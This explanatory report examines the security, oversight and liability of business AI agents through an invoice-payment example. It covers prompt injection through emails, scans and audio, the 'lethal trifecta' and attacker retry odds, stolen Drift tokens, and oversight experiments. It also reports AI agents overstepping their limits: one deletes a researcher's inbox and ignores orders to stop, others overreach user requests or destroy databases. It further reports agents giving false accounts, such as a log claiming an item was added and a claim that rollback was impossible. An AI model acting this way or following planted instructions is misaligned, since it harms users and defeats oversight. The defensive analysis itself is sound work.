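This attack did not require Copilot to have permission to change any records. Limiting Copilot to the employee's own access would not have helped either, because the employee's emails and spreadsheets are what an attacker might want. Least privilege can reduce how much an attacker gets, but an assistant that searches a person's files must be able to read them.

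The repair took about five months. Aim reported the flaw in January, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, and more problems emerged in May. Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed. He blames a basic design flaw in agents, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Gruss sells protection for AI systems, so his remark that he "would be terrified" to introduce agents deserves some caution. His diagnosis doesn't rest on his word alone, because anyone can check that a model receives an email and the user's request as one input.

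Other flaws in Copilot have followed, including one that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Software can disclose information for many reasons, so this flaw is not in itself evidence of another prompt injection.

Multimodal agents give attackers more places to hide instructions. A scanned invoice can contain text that is too small or faint for a clerk to notice but clear enough for the model to read. A filter that checks only the words of an email will miss a sentence inside an attached picture. Even if the filter converts the picture to text first, it may read it differently from the model it is protecting. A voice agent could hear an instruction in a recording that someone plays over the phone, and an agent that works through screens may read one in an advertisement or a customer's comment next to the form it is filling in.

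### Private data, outside content and a way out

An outsider can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the outsider can influence, and has some way to send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, the outsider may still be able to disrupt the agent's work but cannot use this route to obtain the firm's data.

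Some ways for data to leave a system are easy to overlook because they don't involve an email tool. When a program displays an image from the web, it contacts an outside server, and the address it requests can contain information. Search queries, calendar invitations and comments on shared documents can also send information out.

The invoice agent meets all three conditions, and each is part of its job:

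| Condition | In the invoice example | How to remove it | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Contracts, prices and other suppliers' emails | Give the agent only the invoice and its purchase order | It cannot look for duplicates among older invoices |
| Outside content | Emails and scans from anyone who knows the address | Accept only structured data from suppliers who log in | Small suppliers may be unable or unwilling to change |
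| A way out | Replies to suppliers, web pages, shared files | Save replies as drafts and block other connections | A clerk has to send each reply |

In many firms, the agent's ability to send data out would be the easiest to remove. An invoice agent rarely needs to browse the web, and most replies to suppliers can wait until a clerk has time. Removing outside content is harder, because the agent exists to read it. An assistant that ignores all outside email is little help to a salesperson, for example. *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, by the security vendor SOC Prime, describes settings that stop Microsoft's Copilot from processing external emails or opening emails with a sensitivity label, and warns that they may make it less useful.

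Removing one of these conditions prevents theft of data, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a false payment. To cause one, a fraudster needs only an agent that reads outside content and can change a supplier record or release money. An agent without access to private data or the web could still enter the wrong bank details in the accounts. The firm therefore has to consider separately what an outsider could learn through the agent and what they could make it do.

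### What the defences cost

Filtering software examines incoming content for planted instructions before the agent reads it. It is relatively easy to add to an existing agent and can stop crude attacks, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If a filter and model together stop 99% of attacks, and an attacker sends 100 different emails with independent chances of success, the chance that at least one succeeds (the attacker's pass@100) is 63%.

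Real attempts are not independent. A filter that recognises a feature shared by all 100 emails may stop them all, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100. A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made and whether they adapted their attacks to the defence. It also matters whether they tested the model alone or the complete product, and what the agent could do once it obeyed.

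Like other checks, filters also block legitimate work. A supplier's ordinary note, such as "please ignore our previous invoice and pay this one", resembles a planted instruction.

A stronger defence separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. One model reads the email without any tools and returns only named fields, such as the supplier and the amount. Ordinary software checks the format of the fields and passes them to the agent that can use the accounts. This blocks instructions planted in the email because, for example, the amount field accepts only a number. But if there is also a comments field and the agent reads it, a planted instruction can still reach the agent.

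This separation makes the agent less flexible. Suppose the pump supplier writes that two of the three items arrived damaged, and that it will accept payment for the third now and for the other two once they are replaced. No field covers this, so the invoice has to go to a clerk. The lost flexibility matters little to a firm whose suppliers mostly send standard invoices, but it could remove most of the usefulness of an assistant that answers varied customer letters. The fields can also contain false values, so the firm still needs to phone the supplier.

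Gruss expects a lasting solution to require redesigning models, applications or both. Researchers are trying to make models better at distinguishing instructions from data. Success would reduce the need for the other defences, but a firm would find it hard to know when it could safely remove them, because a model that resisted every attack in a test might still fail against one invented later.

Requiring a person to confirm sensitive actions still helps when an attack has fooled the model. If the agent has saved new bank details as pending, the approval request should show the old and new account numbers and the source of the change, taken directly from the systems involved. If the agent writes the request itself, an attacker who controls the agent can also influence what the person reads. Too many requests would make people careless, so a firm should save them for actions such as changing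 bank details, paying a new supplier or sending files outside the firm.

These defences work best in combination, and their order of importance depends on the agent. For the invoice agent, permissions should come first, because a false account number costs the firm almost nothing while it is only in a draft. An assistant that only searches and summarises may have no sensitive action to confirm, so blocking the channels through which data could leave matters more.

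### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

An agent's access to other systems can lead to a breach even if the model makes no mistake and nobody sends it a hostile instruction. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for sales and marketing, to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter those accounts and copy the data. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations might be affected. The security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks were among those that confirmed a breach.

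The attackers presented the Drift chat agent's tokens to Salesforce, which accepted them as it would have accepted a request from Drift. They did not have to persuade the agent to do anything, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. Nor would a rule requiring approval for each of the agent's actions, if it applied only inside Drift.

They also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Employees and customers sometimes paste these into support requests, so a token for customer records can lead to systems that nobody meant to connect to a chat agent. PocketOS's agent also found its token in an unlikely place.

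Least privilege would have helped here in a way that better models could not. A token that lets Drift look up one contact at a time is much less useful to a thief than one that lets it export every support request. A token that expires within an hour limits how long a thief can use it, unless the thief has also stolen the means of renewing it. A customer can also have Salesforce accept requests only from Drift's known network addresses, and raise an alarm when an integration that normally reads a few dozen records a day reads a million.

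Firms often lack a list of such connections. An employee may connect an agent for a trial and forget about it, but the token can keep working until someone revokes it. If the invoice agent's supplier sold the agent to 700 manufacturers and kept all their tokens in one place, a thief would need to break into only the supplier to steal them, even if each manufacturer had checked its own permissions carefully.

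## Human oversight of agent actions

An agent with limited access can still make mistakes. An invoice agent that can only create drafts can put the wrong amount in one, and someone has to notice before the firm pays. Human oversight means checking what an agent does and correcting or stopping it. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers at least four arrangements with different demands on the person.

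Approval requires a person to agree before the agent carries out an action. In monitoring, someone watches the actions as they happen and can stop or reverse them. In a review of finished work, a person checks the result. With rules written in advance, a person decides how to treat a class of actions, and software applies that decision to each case.

| Kind of oversight | Time | Knowledge | View of the facts | Power to stop the action |
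|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A little for each action, while the agent waits | Whether this action is right | The proposed action and independent evidence for it | Full, if the software really waits |
| Monitoring | Constant attention, mostly to correct work | What normal work looks like | Live actions, at a speed a person can follow | Depends on a stop control that works before the next action |
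| Review of finished work | A block of time for each job, when it suits the reviewer | What a correct result looks like | The result and the original documents | None; the reviewer can only reverse or repair |
| Rules written in advance | Setting up, then occasional revision | Which cases are likely to come up | None of the individual cases | Full for forbidden actions, if the software recognises them |

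A reviewer needs time, knowledge, the facts and the power to refuse, and can fail for lack of any one of them. A manager who approves a payment after the agent has changed the supplier's account number has the time, knowledge and power to refuse it, but lacks the facts needed to spot the change. A clerk who checks the payment against the original documents on Friday may spot the false number, but the money left two days earlier and the clerk can no longer stop the payment.

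People need a way to stop an agent that the agent can't override. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. As in the two database deletions, instructions were not enough, even though the researcher had noticed the problem.

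Firms can combine the four kinds of oversight. If an agent's invoices have no effect until someone releases them, a review of finished work also serves as approval, and the reviewer can look at the whole job instead of one action at a time. This is probably the best arrangement for work that can wait a few hours, but it doesn't suit an agent on the phone with a customer.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

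All of these arrangements need people who pay attention and understand the work, even if only to write the rules. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents erode both attention and understanding. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It starts from the premise that nobody can test an agent for everything it might do, because the agent chooses its own steps, so someone has to supervise it while it works. They argue that several things make that person worse at supervising.

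One problem for human oversight is that an agent that asks permission for every action produces a stream of requests, most of them harmless. Approval fatigue sets in when people keep agreeing without looking closely. Some of the evidence is about agents, including Anthropic's account of Claude Code and complaints from individual users, but it comes from practice, not controlled studies. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on older research, such as a 2013 paper by Cummings and colleagues on boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

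Agents also produce more material than a person can follow, including plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents. The evidence for this premise comes more directly from agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu studied developers who oversee programming agents and found that even experienced ones took shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

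Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Most research on both is about systems that give advice. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, ran experiments in 2021 on people making decisions with AI recommendations. The same biases probably affect people who approve an agent's actions, but they judge a sequence of actions rather than a single recommendation, so the size of the effect could be different.

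The last premise is that people lose skills they don't practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. She called this an irony of automation. The recent evidence comes from uses of AI other than agents, and includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies and a small body of work on people who write essays with a language model. Developers in the agent research do describe feeling distant from the code they have to review, but those reports do not measure loss of skill.

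The paper concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer", but this combines two problems that have different remedies. Fatigue builds up within a session, and a break or fewer prompts may relieve it. Skill fades over months because people stop doing the work themselves, which would happen even if they didn't oversee anything. A clerk who spends every morning approving an agent's invoices but still enters fifty by hand each week may get tired without losing her skill. To show that oversight does more than tire people, researchers would have to test the same people's ability to find errors before and after months of supervising an agent.

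Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that training could weaken oversight, though they don't claim to have observed this in agents. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could teach agents to write confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make oversight even harder. This is plausible because research on chatbots has found that users tend to prefer models that agree with them.

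People may learn to oversee agents, as they learned to judge search results. Adapting will be harder because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise, and because agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. These difficulties do not show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users do, which is consistent with some adaptation.

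Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools such as clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem, and some of their own proposals would improve the interface. But explanations can be wrong, and they can make people trust a bad answer more. A better display also can't make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of knowledge of the subject.

Most business work would still need human oversight even if developers trained models to share people's aims, because a well-intentioned agent can still read 1,830 as 1,380. The most sweeping objection to oversight is that such training will make it unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated such training, and that user ratings are a poor guide to whether users checked anything.

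The proposed remedies include changes to both the software and the way work is organised. A clerk could write down the amount she expects from the purchase order before seeing the agent's figure, which guards against anchoring. A firm could rotate staff between overseeing the agent and doing the work unaided. It could also make sure that whoever approves the work doesn't gain when it goes through quickly, as a manager with a target for invoices per hour would.

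Planting errors would be the most direct way to test whether oversight works. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of threats into their X-rays. A firm could add ten false totals to a month's invoices and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes any they miss before payment. However, the results could end up in an employee's performance review, and staff may learn to look for the planted errors instead of real ones. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike software that reduces their overreliance by forcing them to think.

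### What people miss in an agent's record

The most obvious remedy for too much material is a better display. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, tested several displays in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They ran three studies of 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites and shows the user its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Participants in the first two studies were employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

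In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse important actions. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct figure.

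Five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetisers and one of nine pizza orders also went wrong. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the basket, which contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Reading it more carefully would not have helped, because the log was false.

Participants who noticed a problem did not always intervene either. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said that this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

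The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task for participants, who had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation design explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

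| Summary | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These differences are suggestive at best. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, and each summary had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier tasks. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

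Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But a sensible sequence of steps can contain a bad one, which is easy to miss in a flowchart even when the overall sequence is clear. In the invoice example, a summary might accurately show that the agent opened the scan, found the purchase order and compared the totals, even if the agent had misread the total and explained the difference as a partial delivery. A list of assumptions would at least show the clerk that the agent had assumed a partial delivery.

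For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. Participants found errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

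The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy from the interface. But the gain in speed is of limited value to a firm if people are more confident in the mistakes they still make. A confident clerk is less likely to phone the supplier or ask a colleague before releasing a payment.

### Approval, model review and advance rules

Another way to spare people's attention is to ask them fewer questions. Yan compared action-by-action approval with two ways of doing this, in an experiment with publicly preregistered hypotheses and main analyses. The analysis covered 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases.

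The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. The overreaching actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Action-by-action approval (34 people).** The participant allowed or refused every one of the 18 actions.
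- **Model review (44 people).** A language model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
- **Advance rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Software then applied these rules. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

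| | Action-by-action approval | Model review | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of all overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The advance rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for differences between actions, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time, although a longer trial might have shown a saving because people write the rules only once.

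The rules explain part of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule is a form of approval, since it postpones the decision until the agent is about to act. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

It is less clear why they approved so many. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so a more permissive group answered them. This makes the comparison of approval rates slightly unfair, but it can't explain the gap. Even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, the people who wrote rules let 60% of overreaching actions through, compared with 40% under action-by-action approval. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. The experiment can't test this, and participants reported feeling about equally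 in control under all three arrangements.

Assignment to groups was not entirely random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the advance-rules group. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the gap between advance rules and action-by-action approval was 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result.

The 40% approval rate counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, and some of it may have been welcome. Under action-by-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would regard as helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. Other approvals are harder to excuse. About a third of the same group let the assistant read private messages. In the group with advance rules, participants approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said the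 assistant should never take.

Approval fatigue can hardly explain these results, since the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. People might take more care when an agent is using their own bank account, but they might also become less careful after a thousand prompts.

A firm could get much more from advance rules than these participants did. They had to set broad rules without knowing what would come up that day, whereas an accounts department knows its own work and can be specific. It could forbid any change to bank details until a clerk has confirmed it through a separate login, and let the agent record ordinary invoices without asking. "Never" rules in the experiment also blocked 11 actions that the task required, but such rules work well where a whole category is off limits. Every private-information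 action in the experiment was overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

Such rules also depend on software correctly identifying the actions they cover. Yan built a program that uses a language model to categorize tools from their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. The participants' results didn't depend on this program, because the categories of their 18 actions were fixed and checked by hand. A firm with few tools can also set and check its categories by hand.

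### Choosing which cases people review

Reviewing everything an agent does may cost as much as doing the work, so many firms will have to choose. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to make that choice from evidence. They work mainly at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI, so the company could benefit if firms adopt formal testing of this kind. Their method, READY, looks for the cheapest review policy that makes the agent and its reviewers together reliable enough:

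1. Run the agent on typical cases with known answers, and record each result along with the agent's stated confidence.
2. Split the cases at random into two halves.
3. On one half, try different confidence thresholds. The firm accepts results above the threshold and sends those below it to a person. Choose the cheapest threshold that meets the reliability target with some margin.
4. Fix that threshold and test it on the other half. The policy passes only if a cautious estimate of its reliability, the lower end of a confidence interval, still meets the target.

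Testing on unseen cases matters because a threshold can fit one set of cases by luck. The reliability of the combined system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If review costs the same for each case, the cheapest policy is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.

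The researchers tested READY on 16 agent systems and 750 questions from clinical audits. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's records, applies the medical standard and gives a verdict with a confidence level. The target was for 76% of verdicts to be correct.

On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, with 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts right. To meet the target, however, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. In the test half, which had 375 cases, that is 147 reviews compared with 111, a difference of 36. The difference comes from the quality of the models' confidence ratings. Sonnet 5 gave a randomly chosen right verdict a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4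 did so about 60% of the time. Both figures are modest and within the range found for models reading scanned documents.

GLM-5.2 seemed to need review for only 10.9% of cases, with an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed the test because the lower end of the estimate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the target with the required margin. Having few confidence values limits the possible thresholds, so a system may have to send far more cases to people than the target requires. The share of cases reviewed at a single target is therefore a rough way to rank systems.

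The weak point is h, the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure it but assumed it was 90%, whoever the reviewers are and however many cases they get. Research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt this. Reviewers who see the agent's verdict first may just agree with it, and low-confidence cases are probably hard for people too. The researchers also calculated how high h would have to be for each policy to pass. Sonnet 5's policy would need 68% of reviewed cases to end up right, and GPT-5.4's would need 81%.

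The target is also low by the standards of most accounts departments. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, so the agent would save little work. Targets above 90% were impossible to meet because the reviewers were assumed to be only 90% reliable. A firm that wants 99% of its payments to be correct would need a better agent, better reviewers, or checks that don't depend on either, such as comparing payments with purchase orders.

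### Reviewing 200 of 1,000 invoices

Suppose the invoice agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. Staff have time to review 200. They could pick these at random, or software could flag the 200 that look most doubtful, for example because the agent's confidence is low or the total differs from the order. Assume that the flagged invoices include 80 of the 100 errors, and that reviewers fix 90% of the errors they see.

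| | Flagged invoices | Random invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Errors among them | 80 | 20 |
| Errors fixed | 72 | 18 |
| Errors left in all 1,000 invoices | 28 | 82 |
| Invoices right at the end | 97.2% | 91.8% |

To reach 97.2% with random review, the staff would have to check 800 invoices instead of 200. At five minutes each, that would take about 67 hours instead of 17.

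The example assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct invoice. READY applies the 90% to all reviewed cases, not just to the errors, so one in ten of the correct invoices under review would end up wrong. Flagged review would then leave 96.0% of invoices right, and random review 90.0%, the same as the agent alone. Random review improves accuracy only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce.

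The example also assumes that reviewers are equally alert in both cases. That may favour random review, because nine in ten of those invoices are correct and a tired clerk could easily stop looking. If the reviewers of flagged invoices fixed only half of the errors they saw, 94.0% of all invoices would still end up right, more than alert reviewers achieve with a random selection. Flags that find 80% of the errors can therefore make up for a good deal of fatigue.

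Finally, the percentages count all errors equally, although a false account number can cost far more than a wrong date. Flags based on the agent's confidence are also poor at catching fraud, because the agent may read a fraudster's account number correctly and be justifiably confident in its reading. The firm should send every change of bank details to a person, however confident the agent is.

The firm also needs to find out whether its flags are as good as it thinks. Checking the flagged invoices can't show this, because the 20 missed errors are among the 800 invoices that nobody looked at. If the staff checked 40 of those 800 at random each month, they would find one error on average, but in roughly one month out of three they would find none. A single sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that the flags work, and the firm could need most of a year to learn how many errors they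 miss.

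## Who answers for what an agent does

If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, several people may have to answer for it in different ways. Someone is responsible for a task if it is part of their job, and accountable if they have to explain what happened and put it right. A person or company is legally liable if a court or regulator can order them to pay compensation or a penalty. A clerk might be responsible for confirming new bank details, and the finance director might be accountable to the board and the supplier, while the company is liable for the unpaid invoice.

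Accountability and liability don't always go together. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane was accountable to his customers whether or not he was liable, and he helped them recover their bookings although no court had decided who was to blame.

A firm can give a task to an agent but can't hold the agent accountable for it. The agent can generate an explanation, but the explanation may be false, as was the Replit agent's statement that a rollback would not work. The agent also has no money to compensate anyone.

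### What each party controls and can see

The model provider trains the language model, and the product vendor builds it into an agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, here the manufacturer. One company can have two of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

| Party | What it controls | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and updates | Text sent to the model and its replies, if it keeps them |
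| Product vendor | Tools, default settings and available approval steps | Errors and tool calls from many customers, if they allow it |
| Deployer | The agent's access, settings and work, and who supervises it | Its own records, approvals and payments |
| Employee | Individual approvals, in the time available | Whatever the approval screen shows |
| Harmed party, such as the supplier | Its own invoices and email security | That the money hasn't arrived |

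The vendor can notice patterns that no single customer can. If its agent overwrites bank details without asking at 40 manufacturers, each manufacturer sees one odd payment, while the vendor can recognise a fault in the product. But the manufacturer, not the vendor, knows whether anybody phoned the supplier, and the supplier has to rely on the manufacturer for an explanation.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

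The best-known decision on a company's liability for its AI concerns a chatbot. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto after his grandmother's death. Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that the website's chatbot told him he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare before the flight or within 90 days after it. He paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days later.

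Air Canada refused. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the correct policy. When Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that he could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

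In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quoted by Low (2024), the tribunal took the airline's second argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said that although a chatbot is interactive, "it is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline is responsible for the information on its website. The words "separate legal entity" are the tribunal's summary, and the airline may never have put the argument so bluntly.

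Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the elements of the claim, negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Because the claim required negligence and not merely a mistake by the chatbot, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

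The case has limited authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially. But the result is easy to defend, because the airline chose to put the chatbot on its website and could correct or remove it. If the chatbot had been held responsible instead, Moffatt could not have collected damages, because it owned nothing.

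### A payment to the wrong account

If the invoice agent replaces the pump supplier's bank details and sends 1,830 to a fraudster, the supplier's claim for payment is simpler than Moffatt's. The supplier doesn't have to show that it relied on anything the agent told it. It delivered the parts, and paying a stranger doesn't ordinarily settle a debt. The manufacturer will probably have to pay again, and the dispute will then be over whether it can recover the second payment from someone else.

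Unlike Moffatt, who could have opened the linked page before he bought the ticket, the supplier had no chance to prevent the payment. The argument that somebody should have checked therefore applies mainly to the manufacturer, which decided that the agent could change bank details without a phone call to confirm them.

The fraudster ought to bear the whole loss but has usually disappeared with the money. A useful principle for everyone else is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This favours leaving it with the manufacturer, which decided what the agent could access, saves money by using it and could have phoned the supplier to check in a few minutes. But a small firm can't inspect a model, and may have believed a vendor's assurance that the product detects fraud. Vendors also have less reason to improve their products if customers always bear the loss.

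The vendor can fix a dangerous default for every customer at once. If its agent overwrites bank details without warning, or shows the approver only the new number, the vendor should bear at least part of the loss. The vendor has a good defense if the manufacturer turned off a confirmation step that was on by default. It can also object that full liability for every payment would greatly raise the price of a cheap product or drive it off the market, though a higher price might just reflect the risk.

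The case against the model provider depends on what went wrong. It is weak if the model accurately copied a fraudster's account number from a convincing invoice, because anyone reading the scan would have copied the same number. It is stronger if the model followed a hidden instruction to mark the new details as confirmed, since the provider is best placed to make models resist such attacks. Even then, the provider didn't decide to connect the model to the payment system, and it may have warned customers that the model wouldn't resist every attack.

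The employee who approved the payment had the power to refuse it, and she deserves much of the blame if she falsely recorded a phone call to the supplier. But if the agent had already changed the supplier record, the two numbers on her screen matched. Disciplining her because her name is in the log would then leave the fault in place for the next clerk.

If the fraudster sent the invoice from the supplier's hacked mailbox, the supplier may share the blame, especially if it knew about the break-in and told nobody. The manufacturer would argue that it relied on the supplier's real email address, but that argument is weak if it had the supplier's phone number on file and could have called to check. The bank could have noticed that the account name didn't match the supplier's, but it was following its own customer's instruction. Banks' duties in such cases differ between countries.

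On balance, the manufacturer should bear the loss unless it can point to a specific fault that it could not reasonably have known about or guarded against. The agent's autonomy alone shouldn't shift the loss to the vendor, because the manufacturer decided how much autonomy to give it.

### Contracts and insurance

The contract between the vendor and the manufacturer may already settle much of this. Business software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over a fixed period and exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Suppose the manufacturer pays $500 a month, the limit is twelve months' fees, and the false account number diverts $60,000 over several payments. The manufacturer can then recover at most $6,000 from the vendor, a tenth of its loss, even if the vendor admits that its product was at fault.

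Large customers can negotiate higher liability limits or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified losses. A precise promise is likely to be more useful than a general assurance such as "industry-standard" accuracy, because both sides can argue for months over what that means. If the contract says that the agent will never activate new bank details without a person's confirmation, the manufacturer only has to show that the agent did so.

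A contract binds only the parties to it. The supplier never agreed to the vendor's liability limit, so the manufacturer can't use it to pay the supplier less. The limit affects only how much of the loss the manufacturer can recover from the vendor.

Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss, but policies written for human mistakes may be poorly suited to agents. A policy against payment fraud may apply when a fraudster deceives an employee. If the agent changed the account and released the payment by itself, the insurer can argue that nobody was deceived. Cover may also depend on the firm having phoned to confirm the new bank details, which it didn't do. A cyber policy may require a break-in to the firm's systems, which would exclude a fraud carried out only by email.

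Negotiated contracts and insurance settlement details are mostly private, so it is hard to know how often firms recover such losses. A firm can ask its insurer in writing whether a payment made by an agent counts as one made by an employee. It should also check that its vendor contract doesn't waive claims the insurer would want to pursue after paying out.

### Laws that bind and guidance that advises

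Few of the new rules on AI would decide who pays for the fraudulent invoice:

| Rule | Binding? | Position in December 2026 | Effect on the invoice dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | Covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | None for the manufacturer's lost money |
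| California's AB 316 | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 | Rules out one defence, if California law applies |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Published in January 2026 | Advice on how to prevent and handle the mistake |

The AI Act divides duties between the provider of a system and its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

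The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider. It is doubtful that overseers can do all that these articles require, given how many errors people missed in the oversight experiments.

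High-risk uses include AI in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. A voice agent that interviews job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that pays suppliers probably would not. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties, for example by modifying a system in certain ways, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

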